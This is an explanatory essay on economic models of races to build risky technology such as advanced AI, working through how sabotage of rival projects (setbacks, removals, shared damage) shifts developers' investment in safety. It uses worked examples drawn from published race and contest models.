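# How the threat of sabotage changes safety investment in races for risky technology

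## Races in which safety costs speed

In a technology race, companies or states compete to be the first to build something powerful, and coming first is worth far more than coming second. Some of these technologies are dangerous to build or switch on. A laboratory in the Soviet biological weapons programme caused an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk. On the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller feared that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. He and his colleagues showed that the danger was remote, but they stayed uneasy until after the Trinity test. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount both cases in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They write that the bomb builders pressed on partly because the American government did not know how far the Germans had got. Most recent writing on such races concerns advanced AI, but most of the theory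 does not depend on the technology being AI.

Safety precautions take people and time that could have gone into finishing first, so a race gives each team a reason to skimp on them. Since 2013, researchers have built a few mathematical models of this incentive. But rivals can also attack each other's work, for example by corrupting software or bombing a building, and the effect on safety is hard to guess. A team that fears an attack might rush to finish before it comes, or slow down to avoid provoking it. A team that has just seen its rival lose a laboratory might relax and test properly. Starting with races without sabotage makes it easier to tell these effects apart.

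A team that drops a month of testing improves its own chance at the prize. The extra danger matters only if that team is the one that launches, and even then most of the damage falls on rivals and on people outside the race. The team therefore weighs the full benefit against only a fraction of the harm. Wioletta Dziuda, who models these races, explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that firms might keep racing even when they expect the technology to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe would hit them even if they stayed out, so they may as well take part and hope to win.

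### The lead divided by enmity

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner then launches its technology, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The losers' safety doesn't affect this risk because they never launch.

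A team's payoff is 1 if it launches safely, 1 − e if a rival launches safely, and 0 if any team causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, which is how much worse a rival's safe launch is for a team than its own. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who launches safely, and when e is 1, a rival's safe launch is as bad for it as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium of this game, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the other's last cut.

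Take two teams that know everything about each other. Call the gap in capability between them the lead, Δ, and let the front team choose safety s. The second team can still win, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. If it does that, it wins for certain, and its payoff is the chance that its launch goes well, which is a hair under s − Δ. If it stays behind, the front team launches and the second team gets (1 − e) × s. Overtaking therefore pays when

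s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s > Δ/e.

So Δ/e is the most safety that the front team can choose without being overtaken by the second team. Choosing less would add unnecessary risk. Where the lead is larger than the enmity, the front team can be completely safe and stay ahead, and s is capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the front team's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.6. The second team then gains nothing by overtaking, because it could do so only with a safety of just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3, while staying behind gives it half of 0.6, or 0.3. With no lead, safety is zero at any enmity above zero, and disaster is certain.

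If the two teams choose simultaneously and enmity is below 1, Δ/e is not the only equilibrium. The second team can set its safety exactly at the overtaking point, so that the front team would lose the race if it were any more cautious. This can also hold the front team at safety levels somewhat below Δ/e. The formula gives the safest of these equilibria, which is also the one the front team would choose if it moved first and the second team could see its choice.

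Because enmity is in the formula's denominator, anything that makes losing less painful increases safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the formula and finds that if all competitors pledge part of the winner's profits to good causes, the effect is the same as reducing enmity. If every firm pledged half the prize to causes it valued as highly as its own profits, enmity would halve and the front team's safety would double, up to the limit of 1.

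If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average lead in a two-team race is one third, so at full enmity the average risk is two thirds. If neither team knew anything about capabilities, including its own, each would choose a safety level of one half, and the risk would fall to one half. The risk is higher when teams know each other's capabilities because they sometimes find that they are nearly tied and then cut safety sharply.

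Two of the assumptions raise these risks. The first, made by Armstrong and colleagues, is that a catastrophe can never be worse for a team than victory by its most hated rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) drop this limit. In their model, two states choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can harm a state more than victory would benefit it. If the harm is large enough, each state pauses out of self-interest.

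Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues turn the gap in scores into a probability of winning. They call the steepness of that relation the decisiveness of the race, and they find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A calculation from their payoffs shows that two states that are equal, know it, and have full enmity would each choose a safety of 2 divided by the decisiveness, capped at 1. Safety is therefore two thirds at a decisiveness of 3 and one fifth at 10, and it falls towards zero as the higher score becomes certain to win.

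### The even race

The effects of sabotage are easiest to follow in a race with some luck and very little algebra, such as the even race. Its numbers do not come from a published paper. They can show the direction of an effect, but not how large it would be in the real world.

Two equal projects each have one unit of effort. A project puts a share x into speed (work to finish first) and the remaining share, s = 1 − x, into safety (work to prevent a catastrophe). Its chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of both speeds, so a project twice as fast as its rival wins two times in three. The winner launches, and the chance that the launch is safe equals the winner's s. Enmity is 1, so a project gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 otherwise.

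These assumptions are common. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The most similar model is in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). Developers buy computing power and split it between safety and performance, a developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and in one variant only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen and colleagues need a computer to find their equilibria, while the even race can be solved by hand.

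Write y for the rival's speed. A project's payoff is its chance of winning times its safety:

(1 − x) × x / (x + y).

At the best choice of x, a small change either way leaves this payoff where it was. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2x)(x + y) = x(1 − x).

Because the two projects are alike, we can look for an equilibrium in which both choose the same speed, y = x. The left side then becomes 2x(1 − 2x), and dividing both sides by x gives 2 − 4x = 1 − x, so x = 1/3 and s = 2/3. The launch ends in catastrophe one time in three, whichever project wins.

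The table gives a project's options when its rival has already settled on a speed of one third.

| Own speed (x) | Own safety (s) | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.300 |

Both projects would nevertheless be better off in a slower race. If each held its speed at 0.1, each would win safely 45% of the time instead of 33%. But nothing in the race would stop either project from speeding up to about 0.23, which would raise its own payoff to 0.54 and leave the other with 0.27.

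A project's best speed also rises with its rival's. It is 0.23 against a rival at 0.1, as above, and 0.37 against a rival at 0.5. (The general formula is √(y(1 + y)) − y, where y is the rival's speed.) If one project speeds up or slows down, the other will therefore do the same somewhat. An attack that changes one project's plans will usually change both.

The one-third figure is quite sensitive to enmity and to how bad a catastrophe is for the racers. If enmity is one half instead of 1, equilibrium speed and risk both fall to one fifth. They also fall to one fifth if enmity stays at 1 but a catastrophe is as much worse than losing as winning is better. Both results agree with the published models, in which safety increases when enmity is lower or when the racers themselves dread a catastrophe.

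Risk per launch is the chance that the technology causes a catastrophe if somebody launches it. Total risk is the chance of a catastrophe from the whole race, counting races that end without a launch. In the even race somebody always launches, so both are one third. If sabotage sometimes prevents any launch, total risk is lower than risk per launch.

### The forms that sabotage can take

An attack may be a setback, which undoes some of a project's progress but leaves it in the race, or a removal, which takes the project out. Corrupting an AI training run is usually a setback. Destroying a project's data centres is closer to a removal, provided that rebuilding takes longer than the rest of the race. A long enough series of setbacks has the same effect as a removal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research problems in AI policy, lists whether anyone could sustain such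 a series as an open question.

The trigger for an attack matters as much as what the attack destroys. Sabotage is unconditional if its likelihood does not depend on how safely the target behaves, and conditional if it becomes less likely as the target acts more safely. A rival that attacks only to win has no reason to spare a careful project and may even prefer to attack one. Proposals for deterrence between AI powers, such as the Mutual Assured AI Malfunction of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), rely on threats that depend on what the target does, but not always on how safely it acts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for instance, gives training a model with some advanced level of hacking ability as an example of a red line. A careful project and a careless one could both cross that line, though the careful one would probably cross it later.

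If an attack comes before the projects choose their safety, the survivors can choose knowing which rivals remain. In the even race, a project that has just lost its only rival wins at any speed above zero, so it can put nearly all its effort into safety and launch at almost no risk. If the attack comes after the choice, the survivor launches with the safety it chose when it still expected competition, so only the anticipation of an attack can change how safe the launch is.

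### A threat that leaves safety where it was

It seems natural that a project which may lose everything tomorrow has less reason to be careful today. That does not follow. Suppose that one project in the even race faces removal with probability q, that q is the same whatever the project does, and that its rival behaves exactly as before. The project's payoff is now

(1 − q) × (1 − x) × x / (x + y).

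The new factor, 1 − q, does not contain x, so it reduces the payoff from every choice, careful or reckless, in the same proportion and leaves the best choice unchanged. With q at 40 per cent, the payoffs in the table fall from 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300 to 0.18, 0.20 and 0.18. The threat leaves the project much worse off, but a speed of one third is still its best option.

Enmity below 1 changes nothing here. A project that is out of the race then gets some value if its rival launches safely, but that value depends on the rival's safety, not its own, so it cannot affect the project's choice. The same is true if a catastrophe is worse than losing.

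This is the neutral case, and it is useful mainly because it fails so easily. It assumes, artificially, that the rival behaves as before. A rival that knows of the threat sees a new chance to win by default, because the other project is gone. Only safety, not speed, improves a default win, so the rival may well change how it splits its effort. Only then would the threatened project have a reason to change its own split.

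In one special case, the threat of sabotage leaves safety choices unchanged even when both projects are free to respond. Suppose that attacks always destroy both projects or neither, as they might between rivals who retaliate at once, and that the chance of losing both is again 40 per cent. Both payoffs shrink by the same factor at every choice, so equilibrium safety remains two thirds and the risk per launch remains one third. But four races in ten now end without a launch, so the total risk falls to 0.6 × 1/3, or 20 per cent. A government that watched only the total would wrongly conclude that the threat had made the projects more careful. If a third party later took up the technology, the attacks might only have delayed the risk.

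Sabotage changes how much projects invest in safety only when some assumption of the neutral case fails. If an attack sets a project back instead of removing it, the attack changes the lead, and so changes how much caution hurts a project's chance of winning. If the rival can respond to a removal, wins by default start to matter. If a project is in danger until it finishes, q varies with speed, and finishing early helps protect the project. The neutral case also assumes that projects can't spend on guards or on attacks of their own. If they can, the money has to come out of speed or safety. If attackers observe the target's safety and hold back accordingly, projects have a new reason to be cautious. Random setbacks make the winner harder to predict, so a little extra speed does less to improve a project's chance of winning.

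### Models that come close

Published models cover sabotage and projects' own choice of safety level separately, but no published model of an AI race appears to combine them. Such a model may exist under another name in the large economics literature on contests and patent races.

Models that let racers choose their level of safety leave out attacks. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that states may attack a rival whose technology threatens to shift the balance of power, but then turn to the dangers of development itself. Other models of shared catastrophe include neither attacks nor a choice of safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that knowledge about safety grows at a fixed rate and leaves the choice of how much to invest in it to companion work. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms decide only when to stop. In *Cooperating against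 Catastrophe* (2026), they let the firms vary their speed, but neither firm controls the pace at which safety advances. They mention proposals to sustain cooperation between the United States and China through threats of sabotage, but the punishment in their own model is a return to racing.

Models that include attacks leave out the choice between safety and speed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a state that is about to gain a decisive advantage and wants to signal that it will not abuse it, while a rival decides whether to start a preventive conflict. The analysis does not cover how safely the first state builds its technology. Contest theorists have modelled sabotage for decades. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) lists several models in which contestants divide their effort between production and hurting the others, including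 one by Konrad from 2000. But those contestants compete for ordinary prizes, and the winner has no catastrophe to avoid.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) comes closest to a combination. In its model, teams advance in rounds, and in each round a team either takes precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or ignores them. Over time, teams copy whichever strategy does well. When unsafe teams move one and a half times as fast as safe ones and the probability of disaster is between about 33 and 78 per cent, unsafe behaviour spreads even though everyone would do better if all teams were safe.

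Han and colleagues then add a strategy that works as a conditional threat of setbacks. A team using it always takes precautions and slows down any opponent that skipped them in the previous round, which also slows the team itself. Their everyday examples are reports to the authorities and refusals to collaborate, but the model also allows slowdowns large enough to stop an opponent or even destroy work already done. The strategy reduces unsafe behaviour in the dangerous band. If punishment brings both teams to a halt and the final prize is large, the punishing strategy has the advantage over the unsafe one throughout the band. When the risk of disaster is low, though, efficient punishment holds back fast development that would have left everyone better off.

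That result is encouraging for conditional threats, but it rests on a race quite unlike the even race. Teams can only choose to be safe or unsafe, with no levels in between. A disaster wipes out only the gains of the team that took the risk, so the model omits the shared harm that makes these races alarming. Only teams that take every precaution themselves sabotage others. Han and colleagues mention that a competitor might launch cyber-attacks merely to get ahead, but they don't model this.

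## Setbacks that shrink or widen the lead

A competitor that sabotages its rival only to get ahead changes the size of the lead between the teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the front team's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, so the size of the lead affects how careful the winner is. Adding a setback to the model requires the further assumption that both teams see the damage before they choose their safety. The calculations below are illustrations based on the published formula.

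Suppose that an attack lowers the front team's capability by b. The lead was Δ and is now Δ − b. If b is larger than Δ, the other team is now in front, by b − Δ, and it behaves as any front team would. So

winner's safety = |Δ − b| / e, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows this calculation for a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5. At that enmity, the winner's payoff equals its safety, and the loser's payoff is half the winner's.

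| Setback to the front team (b) | Who is ahead afterwards | Winner's safety | Payoff of the team attacked | Payoff of the other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original leader, by 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | Original leader, by 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Other team, by 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | Other team, by 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | Other team, by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

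A setback of 0.2 doubles the chance of disaster, from 40 to 80 per cent, and a setback of 0.3 makes disaster certain. Larger setbacks give the other team a lead of its own, so safety recovers. But it passes its original level only when the setback is more than twice the original lead. (A very large lead provides some slack. With a lead of 0.8 and the same enmity, the front team could lose 0.3 and still be completely safe.)

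A trailing team should therefore not want to make a small attack, even if the attack took no resources and nobody retaliated. The team already gets 0.3 from the leader's fairly safe launch, and winning would give it more only if the setback is larger than 0.45. A setback between 0.45 and 0.6 benefits the attacker but makes disaster more likely. In general, this range runs from (2 − e) × Δ to 2Δ, so it is widest between bitter enemies. Misjudging the damage is also dangerous, since an attacker that aims for a setback of 0.8 but achieves only 0.3 produces the worst outcome in the table.

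An attack on the trailing team has the opposite effect. If that team loses 0.2, the lead grows to 0.5 and the front team can be completely safe. The attack even raises the trailing team's payoff from 0.3 to 0.5, because that team was going to lose anyway and the winner is now careful.

The effect on safety therefore depends heavily on which team the attack hits. If a coin toss decided which team lost 0.2 in capability, safety would be 0.2 half the time and 1 the other half, averaging the original 0.6. If the attack always hits the leader, the average falls. With full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a setback of 0.3 to the leader lowers average safety from one third to about one fifth. The setback would have to reach about 0.63 to bring average safety back to one third.

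These results have the same direction even if the higher score does not always win. In a model that includes luck, Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they discover they are far apart, and cut safety drastically when they discover they are close.

### Damage to both teams

If both teams lose the same amount of capability, the lead stays the same. Teams with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 that each lose 0.2 end up at 0.7 and 0.4, and the lead is still 0.3.

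A setback that costs both teams the same percentage of their capability shrinks the lead, because the stronger team loses more. If both teams lose half, they fall from 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.45 and 0.3. The lead falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and at an enmity of 0.5 safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3. An attack on a supplier that both teams depend on might have this effect, as might an exchange of attacks that leaves each side with half its computers.

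Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss sabotage, but their model implies that cutting every team's capability by the same percentage raises risk. They find that risk rises whenever capability matters less compared with skimping on precautions, and an equal percentage cut has the same effect as making capability matter less. With two teams and full enmity, their formulas imply that halving all capabilities raises average risk from 67 to 83 per cent when the teams know each other's capabilities, and from 50 to 75 per cent when they don't know any team's capability, including their own.

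### Attacks that come too late for a change of plan

The formula for setbacks works only if the teams can still adjust. A project can add or drop a month of testing fairly late, but it may be stuck with the basic design of its system years before launch.

Suppose an unexpected attack comes after both teams have committed to their safety levels. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the front team has chosen a safety of 0.6. In the equilibrium where both teams choose at the same moment, the second team is at the overtaking point, with a safety of 0.3. Their scores are level, so any setback to the front team, even one of 0.01, gives the race to the second team. That team launches with a safety of 0.3, and the risk rises from 40 to 70 per cent. The formula would have predicted a safety of 0.58 after a setback of 0.01 and complete safety after one of 0.8, but both predictions are wrong because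 the size of the setback no longer matters.

An unexpected attack on the second team would leave the risk at 40 per cent, since that team would simply lose by more.

Expecting the attack helps only partly. A leading team that knows it will lose 0.2 after it commits will plan as if its lead were already 0.1 and choose a safety level of 0.2. If it only suspects an attack, it has a reason to widen its lead in advance, and cutting safety is one way to do that.

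### When the wider gap is the dangerous one

In the Armstrong model, a team that is far enough behind has no chance of winning, so it can do no harm. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the team that is behind (the laggard) some chance of winning at every stage, and finds that a gap can then be more dangerous than a tie.

In their model, two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both can see both levels. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level, and then decides whether to wait or to launch a version of the technology. It can launch a version as advanced as its knowledge permits, or a less advanced version that it understands better. The more advanced version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and then the race continues. A state at level 3 has mastered the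 technology and can no longer cause a disaster. Enmity means much the same as in the Armstrong model and is always below 1, so a disaster is worse than losing.

Whether anyone launches early depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt with the basic, level-1 version would end the race, one way or the other. Imagine two states tied at level 2. If both wait for full mastery, each has an even chance of losing, which costs it e/2 on average. Launching the basic version now avoids that cost if the attempt ends the race, but brings a small risk of disaster. So launching pays only if

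(chance that the attempt ends the race) × e/2 > (chance that it causes a disaster).

When enmity is low enough, both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk. At somewhat higher enmity, tied states launch the basic version, which they understand fairly well, while a laggard at level 1 still prefers to wait, so a tie is riskier than a gap. At high enmity, the laggard also launches if its basic version has a decent chance of working, even though that version is at the limit of its knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, launching the basic version carries a disaster risk of 1 per cent for a state at level 2 and 11 per cent for a state at level 1. A gap is then riskier than a tie, and the leader may also launch early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

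Sabotage between two rivals who are level in the race would therefore reduce the risk if their enmity is moderate. If they are bitter rivals, it could increase the risk by leaving one of them behind, desperate, and still able to launch its technology. This danger would be smaller if the setback left the victim's technology barely working.

The Armstrong model gives a different answer because in it a weak team can be as safe as a strong one, although it loses the race. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, knowledge makes the technology safer, so a state with less knowledge runs a greater risk with the same version of the technology. A setback that only delays a project is closer to the Armstrong model, while one that reduces the project's understanding is closer to the Stafford model.

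The finding holds under several changes to the model, including a version in which a disaster hurts only the state that caused it and another with more than two states. But it describes only the least risky equilibrium, which is a best case, and the model fixes the pace of research. The finding also depends on the laggard being able to win from behind. If laggards could instead drop out, Stafford and colleagues would expect corner-cutting to peak around the point where one is about to give up. They warn against reading their results as a general case for third countries to help one racer or hinder the other. Reducing enmity may work better, and in their model it never increases the risk.

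### Giving up, catching up or gambling

After a setback, a project can drop out, try to catch up with its precautions intact, or cut them. Dropping out gives it (1 − e) times the rival's safety. Staying in gives it a chance p of launching first with its own safety, s. If S is the rival's safety and k is the cost of staying in the race, staying pays when

p × [s − (1 − e) × S] > k.

Suppose the rival will launch with a safety of 0.8, enmity is 0.5, and the damaged project could launch hastily with a safety of 0.6. Dropping out is then worth 0.4 to the project. If it has a 10 per cent chance of coming first, staying in adds 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.02. At full enmity, staying in adds 0.06. A large setback lowers the project's chance of coming first and so encourages it to give up, while enmity encourages it to stay in the race.

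This treats the rival's safety as fixed, but the rival will usually react. Suppose that, in the even race, an attack halves the speed one project gets from each unit of effort, and both projects then choose again. The damaged project puts more into speed, and its safety falls from 0.67 to 0.62. Its rival puts less into speed, and its safety rises to 0.72. The damaged project now wins only 40 per cent of the time. Because the more careful project is now more likely to win, the risk per launch falls slightly, from 33 to 32 per cent. If the attack instead cuts the damaged project's speed per unit of effort to a quarter, its safety is 0.59, its rival's is 0.77, and the risk is 29 per cent.

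The victim of the attack cuts corners, but the race as a whole becomes a little safer. These effects are far smaller than in the Armstrong model, because luck gives both projects a reason to keep racing however large the gap between them. The effects reverse if the attack hits a project that was ahead and brings the two level.

Economists have studied gambling by people who are behind, mostly in promotions and sports. *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments* (Kräkel and Sliwka, 2004) shows exceptions to the usual view that the weaker contestant should take risks because it has little to lose, while the favourite should play safe. In the model, a contestant's result is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Two contestants first choose between a steady method and a risky one, which gives luck more influence, and then decide how hard to work.

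More luck improves the weaker contestant's chances. If the gap in ability is 1 and the combined effect of luck has a standard deviation of 0.5, the weaker contestant wins about 2 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1, it wins 16 per cent of the time. But Kräkel and Sliwka point out that luck also affects effort. Neither side has much reason to work when the result is nearly certain, so both work harder when luck makes it less certain. By their formula, both contestants' effort more than doubles in this example. When the prize is large compared with the burden of effort, the extra work outweighs the better odds, and a contestant who is far behind may prefer the less risky method.

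Between similar contestants, however, extra luck reduces effort. It makes hard work less decisive, so both work less and both prefer the risky method. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, finds that such contests lead to too much risk and too little effort, and that giving the top prize to the most moderate result can correct both. Being behind is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a project to gamble.

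If two projects bet on the same untested method, they will probably succeed or fail together, and the one behind will stay behind. *Risk-taking tournaments* (Nieken and Sliwka, 2010) finds that risk-taking depends on both the size of the lead and how closely the outcomes of the risky choices are linked. Participants in its laboratory experiment mostly behaved as the theory predicted.

Cutting safety differs somewhat from gambling in these contests. A tournament gamble widens the range of the contestant's own results and harms no one else. Skipping tests is a fairly reliable way to gain speed, and the danger comes after winning. It resembles a tournament gamble when a project would otherwise almost certainly lose, an early launch might or might not work, and the project regards a catastrophe as little worse than losing. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the laggard that launches at the limit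 of its knowledge fits this description. A damaged project that bets on an unproven research method is also gambling, but it may be as careful as before. If the bet brings it back into contention, its rival has a reason to speed up, and the rival will become less careful where speed requires cutting safety.

Some experimental evidence suggests that falling behind encourages recklessness, but it is rather thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race in which unsafe development was 1.5 times as fast as safe development. Participants who were behind tended to choose the unsafe option more often. But this pattern came from an exploratory analysis, and when regressions separated it from other influences, it held clearly only after rounds in which both players had been safe. An opponent's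 unsafe choice in the previous round predicted unsafe choices more strongly than being behind did. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment cannot show what people would do if their recklessness endangered everyone.

In one of the equilibria that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the firm behind always develops at full speed, while the firm ahead may pause until the other catches up. After that, neither moves faster than safety research. The leader gives up its advantage by waiting, so waiting is less attractive when the gap is wide. A setback to the follower could therefore lead the firm ahead to keep racing when it would otherwise have paused.

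Sabotage can also undermine agreements to avoid a race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard stays out of the most dangerous research. The leader keeps its promise because the laggard could start racing again. When the rewards for coming first are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Sabotage that set the laggard too far back would make its threat to race no longer credible, and the leader would have no reason to keep sharing. But where small advances bring little immediate benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind may agree not to compete, so a wider gap can help prevent a race.

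### Damage to safety work

An attack can also damage safety work directly, even if the attacker doesn't intend it to. Experienced safety staff may leave or be unable to work, monitoring tools may fail, or the system may become less reliable than it was in earlier tests.

Suppose an attack in the even race wipes out finished safety work at one project and cuts its chance of a safe launch by 20 percentage points. If nobody notices, both projects carry on as before, and the risk per launch rises from 33 to 43 per cent. If both notice, the damaged project shifts some effort from speed to repairs, its rival slows down slightly, and the risk rises only to 39 per cent. Damage to monitoring is therefore especially harmful, because it can hide the rest of the damage.

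Noticing the attack does not always help. If the attack instead makes all of the project's safety work one fifth less effective, the project's payoffs all shrink in proportion, as in the neutral case. Its best split between speed and safety stays the same, so the risk is 40 per cent whether or not anyone notices the attack.

Losing experienced people may be worse than losing equipment. Stafford and colleagues mention well-trained engineers among the factors that determine how much performance and safety a state can combine. If losing them sets a project back from level 2 to level 1, and the project launches the basic version anyway, the risk in the example above rises from 1 to 11 per cent.

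In theory, damage that everyone knows about can have the opposite effect. Stafford and colleagues show that making a technology safer sometimes increases total risk, because states then launch versions that they would otherwise have considered too dangerous. By the same argument, making it more dangerous can reduce total risk. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, states always launch their most advanced version at once if its disaster risk is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold back. Above 20 per cent, the leader can wait too, and the total risk is lower. An attack that visibly raised the disaster risk from 15 to 21 per cent could make the race safer, but only if it did so for both states and neither was desperate to win. At an enmity of 0.6, the disaster risk has to be higher before the states hold back.

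Fudenberg and Koh have a related result for attacks that slow down safety research. Call the fixed rate at which the firms' shared safety knowledge grows g, compared with a top speed of 1 for the firms themselves. If the chance of disaster per unit of time is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, the firms can keep to a safe pace only if that chance is at least

(1 − g) × (α − β),

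where α is how quickly a firm's own progress raises its profits and β is how quickly its rival's progress lowers them. With α at 2 and β at 1, the minimum is 0.5 when safety grows at half the firms' top speed. If sabotage halves the growth of safety, the minimum rises to 0.75. A disaster rate of 0.6 would have been enough to hold the firms back before the attack, but afterwards they would race. Keeping pace with safety now means giving up more growth, while the danger of racing ahead is the same as before.

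## Removing a rival, and who then wins

A setback leaves both projects in the race, but a removal can leave one project to win by default. As in the neutral case, a project's choices depend on its rival's chance of removal, not its own. Once the rival is gone, extra speed has no value, but safety still determines whether the launch goes well.

### Wins by default

Take the even race and suppose that attacks remove each project with probability q, after both have divided their effort between speed and safety. The two removals are independent, so losing one project makes it neither more nor less likely that the other will go too. A project with speed x, facing a rival with speed y, has a payoff of

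(1 − q) × (1 − x) × [q + (1 − q) × x / (x + y)].

The first factor is the chance that the project survives, and the second is its safety. The bracket is its chance of winning if it survives: either its rival is gone, or it has to win the contest as before. The first factor again makes no difference to the best choice of x. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero, and then setting y = x because the projects are alike, gives

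(1 − q)(1 − x) / 4x = (1 + q) / 2.

The left side is what a little more speed adds to the payoff, and the right side is what the lost safety takes away. The solution is

x = (1 − q) / (3 + q).

| Chance of removal (q) | Safety | Share of wins that are by default | Chance of a launch | Total risk | Payoff of each project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0% | 100% | 33% | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 18% | 99% | 29% | 0.351 |
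| 0.2 | 0.75 | 33% | 96% | 24% | 0.360 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 46% | 91% | 19% | 0.358 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 67% | 75% | 11% | 0.321 |

With q at 0.2, safety rises from 0.67 to 0.75 and total risk falls from 33 to 24 per cent. About eight of those nine percentage points come from more careful launches. The other one comes from the 4 per cent of races in which both projects are gone and nobody launches. At an enmity of one half, risk per launch also falls, from 20 to 14 per cent.

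The last column is rather surprising. Each project does better when both face a 20 per cent chance of removal than when neither does. Both would have gained from a slower race all along, but neither could slow down alone, and the threat slows them both. (The payoffs leave out everything else that an attack destroys, including lives.)

If only one project is exposed, again with a 20 per cent chance of removal, the other can win by default, so it raises its safety to 0.74. The exposed project cannot win that way, but it faces a slower rival, so it raises its safety slightly, to 0.69. The risk falls to 28 per cent.

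The closest published work to this calculation is Lim and Matros (2009), *Contests with a stochastic number of players*. It studies a contest for an ordinary prize, with no risk of catastrophe, in which each player takes part with some independent probability. With two players, the standard formula for such contests implies that each spends a quarter of the prize times the chance that the other takes part, so doubt about the rival always reduces spending. With more than two players, Lim and Matros find that individual spending is highest at an intermediate probability of taking part. A small chance that some rivals are missing can therefore make players spend more. The even race is less sensitive to this effect, because the possibility of winning by default also makes safety more valuable. With three projects and q at 0.2, safety still rises, but only from 0.60 to 0.65.

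People in contest experiments seem to respond to the chance of having no rival. They usually spend more than theory predicts, but Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2017), in *Contests with group size uncertainty*, found no such overspending when participants had a real chance of being the only contestant.

### What the result depends on

Speed depends on c, the chance that the rival is gone given that the project itself has survived. In general, speed is (1 − c)/(3 + c), and c equals q only because the two removals are independent. If attacks destroy both projects or neither, c is zero and safety stays at two thirds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes sabotage that escalates from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. Rivals may well depend on the same chip factories, so an attack on those factories could hit them all, and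 nobody could then expect to win by default.

An attacker that can strike only once has the opposite effect. If it removes one project or the other, each with 20 per cent probability, then c is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and safety rises to 0.77. Since somebody always launches, the risk is 23 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that survivors cannot change course. If they learn who is left and can divide their effort again, a project that is alone becomes almost completely safe, while two surviving projects return to a safety of two thirds. With q at 0.2, both survive 64 per cent of the time, so total risk is 0.64 × 1/3, or 21 per cent, compared with 24 per cent if survivors don't learn who is left. Not knowing makes them safer when both survive but more dangerous when only one does, and in the even race the second effect is always larger. If a saboteur hides its success, its rivals, and perhaps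 its own side, will keep racing against a project that no longer exists.

In *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, Stäbler (2024) finds the same difference in a contest for an ordinary prize. Contestants who know they are alone make no effort, while those who are alone without knowing it still work hard. Participants in Stäbler's experiment behaved similarly. The organiser wants effort, so it gains by keeping the number of contestants secret. In a race where speed comes at the expense of safety, the extra effort would make the outcome less safe.

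It is less clear whether real projects relax when a rival drops out. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, the former American nuclear planner, who observed that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was apparent that Germany would lose the war. A project can have reasons to hurry other than its original rival.

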